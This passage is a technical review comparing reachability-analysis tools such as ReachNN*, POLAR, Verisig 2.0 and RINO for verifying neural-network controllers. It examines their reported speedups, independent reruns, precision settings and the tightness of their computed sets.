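Fan and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first work to use verification knowledge to guide the training of networks in closed-loop control. The general idea of changing a network to make it easier to verify was older. In August 2019, Shriver, Xu and colleagues presented R4V in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*. R4V removes layers or neurons from a network and then distils the original into the smaller one. One of their examples was DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. The verifier Neurify spent an average of 5.6 hours on each of ten properties of the original network and returned Unknown every time. It proved all ten on the reduced network, in about 41 minutes each.

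However, Shriver and colleagues verified the network alone, with no plant and no sequence of control steps. The properties they checked required slightly altered images to produce nearly the same output. R4V also simplifies the architecture, whereas Fan and colleagues keep it and lower L. Fan and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 method by Bastani and others that turns a trained controller into a decision tree for easier verification, though it handles only discrete actions. Fan and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore defensible for neural controllers in a closed loop with a plant, but too strong if read as covering distillation for verification in general.

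### From a small L to training with the verifier

Some of the same researchers returned to a weighted penalty in *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They combined several existing controllers and distilled the mixture into a single network. To keep L small, they penalized large weights and trained the network on slightly disturbed states, so that nearby states had to produce similar outputs. They also distilled the same mixture without these measures, which makes the comparison fairer than most of the earlier ones.

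For an oscillator with two state variables, the extra measures reduced L from 20.5 to 7.6. The time to compute an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves, fell from about 11 hours to 32 minutes. On a system with three state variables, L fell less, from 12.1 to 7.1. The analysis of the plain student still crashed after 12 steps, while the student with the smaller L passed within minutes. Control did not get noticeably worse, as Wang and colleagues found that the share of simulated starting states from which the system stayed safe changed by between −0.4 and +1.4 percentage points across three systems.

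L is only a stand-in for what makes a network hard to verify, and other researchers have targeted the difficulty more directly. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the neurons of image classifiers to stay on or off across all small changes to an image, because a verifier may have to consider both cases for every neuron that can switch. They report speedups of up to 450%. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), De Palma combined distillation with certified training, whose loss includes bounds like those a verifier computes. The students were easier to certify than their teachers.

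Researchers have also applied certified training to controllers. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares it with the common approach of searching for counterexamples and adding them to the training data. For a quadrotor, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes training a controller together with a contraction metric, a function used to show that neighbouring runs converge, so that the trained pair has a formal guarantee.

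The closest successor to the retraining in ReachNN* is probably *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). It criticizes the inefficient cycle of training a network, failing to certify it and training again, which ReachNN* users go through to turn an Unknown result into a Yes. It proposes a reachability analysis that supplies gradients, so that training can shrink the reachable sets directly instead of lowering L, which may not shrink them.

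Limiting L is still useful in 2026, but it no longer has to be done by retraining an existing controller. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) limits L from the start by using Lipschitz networks, which are designed for this purpose. It trains both the controller and a Lyapunov function, whose decrease along every run proves stability, and then checks the result with an algorithm suited to graphics processors.

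## Measured speed and tightness, and later reruns

Fan and colleagues reported that ReachNN* was 7 to 422 times faster than the 2019 prototype. Their table covers 12 controllers for three plants. Benchmark 1 is the plant of the running example, and benchmark 2 is another system with two state variables. Benchmark 6 has four state variables and is a cart on a spring, steered by swinging a weight. ReachNN* ran on a desktop computer with a 12-core 3.6 GHz processor and an Nvidia RTX 2060 graphics card.

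| Controller | Result | Prototype | ReachNN* | Printed speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | Yes | 3,184 s | 26 s | 112 |
| 1, sigmoid | Yes | 779 s | 76 s | 10 |
| 1, tanh | Unknown | 543 s | 76 s | 7 |
| 1, ReLU and tanh | Yes | 589 s | 76 s | 7 |
| 2, ReLU | Yes | 128 s | 5 s | 25 |
| 2, sigmoid | Yes | 280 s | 13 s | 21 |
| 2, tanh | Unknown | 642 s | 71 s | 9 |
| 2, ReLU and tanh | Yes | 543 s | 25 s | 21 |
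| 6, ReLU | Yes | 7,842 s | 1,126 s | 7 |
| 6, sigmoid | No(7) | 32,499 s | 77 s | 422 |
| 6, tanh | No(7) | 3,683 s | 11 s | 334 |
| 6, ReLU and tanh | Yes | 10,032 s | 1,410 s | 7 |

The median speedup is about 16. The first row contains a small error, since 3,184 divided by 26 is 122, not 112.

Ten of the prototype's times match those in the 2019 paper to the second, so Fan and colleagues apparently reused them instead of running the prototype again. The 2019 paper gives no times for the two rows marked Unknown. The prototype's time in one of those rows, 543 s, is the same as the mixed controller's time on benchmark 2, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

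### The two largest speedups

The speedups of 422 and 334 times come from runs that did not settle whether the controllers reach the target. Both ended in "No(7)", the "No" at step 7 described earlier, which does not rule out reaching the target by step 10. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) defines a property as disproved only if the tool's computed set at the last control step misses the target entirely. Verisig's 2019 proofs that both controllers do reach the target took only about 35 s each.

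The group behind POLAR, a later tool, includes all five ReachNN* authors. They reran ReachNN* for comparison, but it ran out of memory on benchmark 6 on their 16 GB computer, so they moved those runs to a 128 GB machine whose processor and graphics card they do not name. In 2021, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues independently reran the sigmoid and tanh controllers for *Verisig 2.0*, using an Intel Xeon processor and an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

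| Benchmark 6 controller | ReachNN*, 2020 | POLAR authors' rerun | Verisig 2.0 authors' rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes, 1,126 s | Yes, 1,130 s | not run |
| sigmoid | No(7), 77 s | Yes, 13,350 s | Yes, 13,402 s |
| tanh | No(7), 11 s | Yes, 2,416 s | Yes, 2,524 s |
| ReLU and tanh | Yes, 1,410 s | Yes, 1,413 s | not run |

ReachNN* can therefore prove the property for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but one proof takes hours and the other most of an hour. The ReachNN* proofs reported in the POLAR paper were only 2.4 and 1.5 times faster than the prototype's recorded runs. These ratios may slightly understate ReachNN*'s speedup, because the prototype may have stopped at step 7.

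The successful proofs took 173 and 220 times as long as the 2020 runs. A slower machine probably isn't the cause, since the ReLU and mixed controllers took almost exactly as long as before. The three extra control steps aren't enough to explain the slowdown either. The 77-second run averaged 11 seconds per step over seven steps, so the three extra steps would have had to average more than 4,400 seconds each.

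The networks may have changed. All the papers give the same starting box and layer sizes for this benchmark, but none lists the weights. Alternatively, the reruns may have used a finer sampling precision. With four inputs, a precision about four times finer would need over 200 times as many samples, which would account for both differences.

Ivanov and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 is up to 268 times faster than ReachNN*. That figure comes from the same sigmoid controller that made ReachNN* look 422 times faster than its predecessor. ReachNN* took 13,402 s on it, and Verisig 2.0 took 50 s on 40 processor cores. On most of the other benchmarks the gap was much smaller, and on the sigmoid controller of benchmark 5 ReachNN* was faster, at 31 s against 51 s.

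Two verdicts did not reproduce, both on benchmark 2. Fan and colleagues got Unknown for the tanh controller and Yes for the mixed one, but the POLAR paper reports the reverse. Ivanov and colleagues also got Unknown for tanh, so the POLAR table probably has the two verdicts swapped.

### Did the graphics processor make the difference?

Both papers on the tool list the same processor, so only the graphics card and the code differ in the comparison with the prototype. Fan and colleagues did not run the new code without the card, which would have separated the two effects.

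Someone else did. In 2022, Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, compared their own tool with ReachNN* on a Mac, with no graphics processor in use. Their times can be set beside those from the two reruns with graphics cards:

| Sigmoid controller | Prototype, 2019 | GTX 1050 Ti (POLAR) | RTX 2080 Ti (Verisig 2.0) | No graphics processor (RINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 779 s | 73 s | 69 s | 67 s |
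| Benchmark 2 | 280 s | 12 s | 32 s | 26 s |
| Benchmark 3 | 1,467 s | 141 s | 130 s | 140 s |
| Benchmark 4 | 253 s | 22 s | 20 s | 21 s |
| Benchmark 5 | 8,842 s | 41 s | 31 s | 33 s |

ReachNN* was at least ten times faster than the prototype even without a graphics processor, and adding one made little difference except perhaps on benchmark 2. The ordinary processors also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graphics processor. But if sampling on the graphics processor had been the main source of the speedup, the times without one, in the last column, should be much longer than those in the two columns before it. The new code probably also evaluates large batches of samples efficiently on an ordinary processor, and most of the remaining time may go into Flow*.

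These benchmarks have only two or three inputs. The graphics processor should matter most on benchmark 6, which has four, but ReachNN* ran out of memory on that benchmark on Goubault and Putot's 16 GB machine, so the most useful test of the graphics processor is missing.

Different precision settings could also have affected the speedups. The two papers list different values for eight of the 12 controllers, and for all four on benchmark 6, where the 2019 paper lists 0.001 and the tool paper lists 0.01. If both numbers are the sampling precision, the new runs needed up to 10,000 times fewer samples, which alone could explain any speedup in the table. However, the tool paper's caption labels its number an "error bound", while the 2019 paper lists the precision and the resulting error bound in separate columns.

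The 0.001 may also be a misprint. For four of the other five ReLU controllers in the 2019 paper, the error bound is just below the chosen precision, such as 0.0049 for a precision of 0.005. For the ReLU controller of benchmark 6, the bound is 0.0097, which fits a precision of 0.01 much better than 0.001. If the precision was 0.01, the settings on benchmark 6 were the same.

### How tight the computed sets are

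A fast analysis is of little use if its sets are too large to prove anything. The tool paper shows plots of the flowpipes but gives no widths, so the measurements come from competitors. Goubault and Putot list the final sets for the tanh controller of benchmark 1, one of the two that ReachNN* could not verify until Fan and colleagues had retrained them:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
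| ReachNN* | −0.016 to 0.160 | 0.079 to 0.333 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 0.020 to 0.123 | 0.133 to 0.281 |
| RINO | 0.013 to 0.135 | 0.181 to 0.232 |

The ReachNN* set extends slightly beyond the target in both directions, while the other two sets lie inside it. Both of the other tools could therefore verify the original controller, and RINO did so in about a second. ReachNN* returned Unknown because of its own over-approximation. For this controller, a tighter analysis makes retraining unnecessary, so the proof covers the network that the user started with.

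Goubault and Putot conclude that RINO is always more precise than ReachNN*, by a factor of about 2 to 10. The intervals they list support the general point, but the factor varies more widely, with ReachNN* sets 1.04 to 14.4 times as wide as RINO's. For the tanh controller above, their comparison table mistakenly uses the widths that ReachNN* produced for the sigmoid controller, which makes ReachNN* look slightly tighter than RINO in x₁. With the correct widths, the ReachNN* set is 1.4 times as wide as RINO's in x₁ and 4.9 times as wide in x₂.

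The comparison also depends on the tools' settings. When Goubault and Putot reduced RINO's time step from 0.05 to 0.01, its final set for this controller grew to [−0.046, 0.193] × [0.096, 0.315], which no longer fits in the target. At that step, ReachNN* was tighter in x₁ and only 16% wider in x₂. For ReachNN*, Goubault and Putot used the settings from the Verisig 2.0 authors' software package, which they supposed gave good results. Someone who knew the tool better might have got tighter sets.

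RINO can also compute inner approximations, which contain only states that the system can reach. If an inner approximation touches an unsafe region, the system is unsafe. This can prove a system unsafe in cases where ReachNN* has to answer Unknown because a flowpipe partly overlaps the region. However, RINO requires differentiable activation functions, so it cannot handle ReLU.

The excess in ReachNN*'s sets was a bigger obstacle on longer or larger problems. In the mountain car benchmark, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Huang and colleagues found that POLAR and Verisig 2.0 could follow the car for all 150 control steps, while ReachNN* completed 90. In a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables, ReachNN* completed only 3 of 50 steps.

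### Approximating one neuron at a time

POLAR avoids ReachNN*'s large grids by approximating each neuron separately instead of the network as a whole. At each control step it works as follows:

1. It takes the Taylor model of the current states.
2. It multiplies this by the first layer's weights and adds the constants, which gives a Taylor model of each neuron's input.
3. It replaces each activation function with a one-variable polynomial and an error interval that are valid over that neuron's range of inputs.
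4. It inserts the input's Taylor model into this polynomial and passes the result to the next layer.

Each activation function takes one input, no matter how many inputs the network has, so the samples lie along a line instead of filling a box. Sampling 60 hidden neurons at 1,000 points each would take 60,000 evaluations, while ReachNN*'s grid could need over a billion for a network with four inputs.

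This also closes the gap in ReachNN*'s proof, because the assumption about the Bernstein polynomial's slope holds when there is only one input.

For ReLU, POLAR finds the exact error with one evaluation at the kink instead of sampling. This works because a Bernstein polynomial never lies below the ReLU function, and the gap between them is largest at the kink. In the earlier single-neuron example, the polynomial ½x² is ⅛ too high there. Lowering it by 1/16 leaves an error of at most 1/16 in either direction.

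Errors can build up when the analysis goes layer by layer. POLAR limits this by storing many of the error intervals together with the matrices that later layers apply to them, and evaluating them only at the end. It also computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. In the hardest test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, POLAR chose the Bernstein polynomial only about 3% of the time, but the analysis failed without it.

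Huang and colleagues report that POLAR settled all 24 cases in benchmarks 1 to 6, while ReachNN* settled 20. POLAR took 19 to 32 seconds on benchmark 6, using one processor core and no graphics card. It also verified the tanh controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2 without retraining them, in 25 and 3 seconds respectively.

Huang and colleagues say that ReachNN* does not scale beyond a few input dimensions and accepts only controllers with a single output. They had an interest in showing that POLAR was better, but they also knew ReachNN* as well as anyone. The single-output limit comes from the implementation, since the 2019 paper had already suggested approximating each output separately. But it kept ReachNN* from running on three of the four larger benchmarks in the POLAR paper, including the quadrotor.

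*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes approximating the whole network at once as "superseded" by layer-by-layer methods. All five people who wrote ReachNN* also co-wrote that paper, so they were judging their own earlier approach. POLAR-Express verified each benchmark 6 controller in under a second.

Part of that improvement may again come from the settings. Wang and colleagues say that the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for controllers without ReLU. But it took 0.75 seconds on the sigmoid controller of benchmark 6, while the POLAR paper reported 30 seconds on a computer with the same description. Wang and colleagues tuned every tool's settings for each benchmark, which could account for some or all of this fortyfold difference. A fortyfold speedup would still only reduce ReachNN*'s 13,350 seconds to about 330, far more than one second.

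### Where such tools stand in 2026

The Lipschitz constant is still useful in this field. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) proved that the whole closed loop is Lipschitz continuous, not just the controller. Their tool, DeepNNC, uses this to search for the extreme values the system can reach, so it doesn't need to approximate the network with a polynomial. They report that it is faster and more accurate than the leading tools on a wide range of controllers.

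The annual ARCH-COMP competition gives a broader view of current tools, although its organizers do not rank them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four participants, which all ran on the same hardware and faced 12 benchmarks. They mention ReachNN only as a past participant. None of the four builds a polynomial from samples of the whole network:

- CORA passes polynomial zonotopes, a type of curved set, through the network layer by layer.
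- JuliaReach uses zonotopes, which have flat sides, for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- CROWN-Reach computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and combines them with Taylor models from Flow*.
- immrax also uses linear bounds, but it treats the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses a slightly different system.

CROWN-Reach is the closest to ReachNN* in overall design, because it pairs Flow* with a network analysis that can run on a graphics processor. But it uses the processor to compute bounds instead of evaluating samples as ReachNN* does, and Sasaki and colleagues say this part can scale to very large networks. CROWN-Reach also splits the starting region into smaller pieces and analyses them in parallel, which can tighten a result without changing the controller.

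The competition still includes Benchmark 6, with the same starting box and target used to test the prototype in 2019. ReachNN* does not accept some other benchmarks, including a simple car model whose controller has 500 neurons and two outputs, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system that switches between nine networks.
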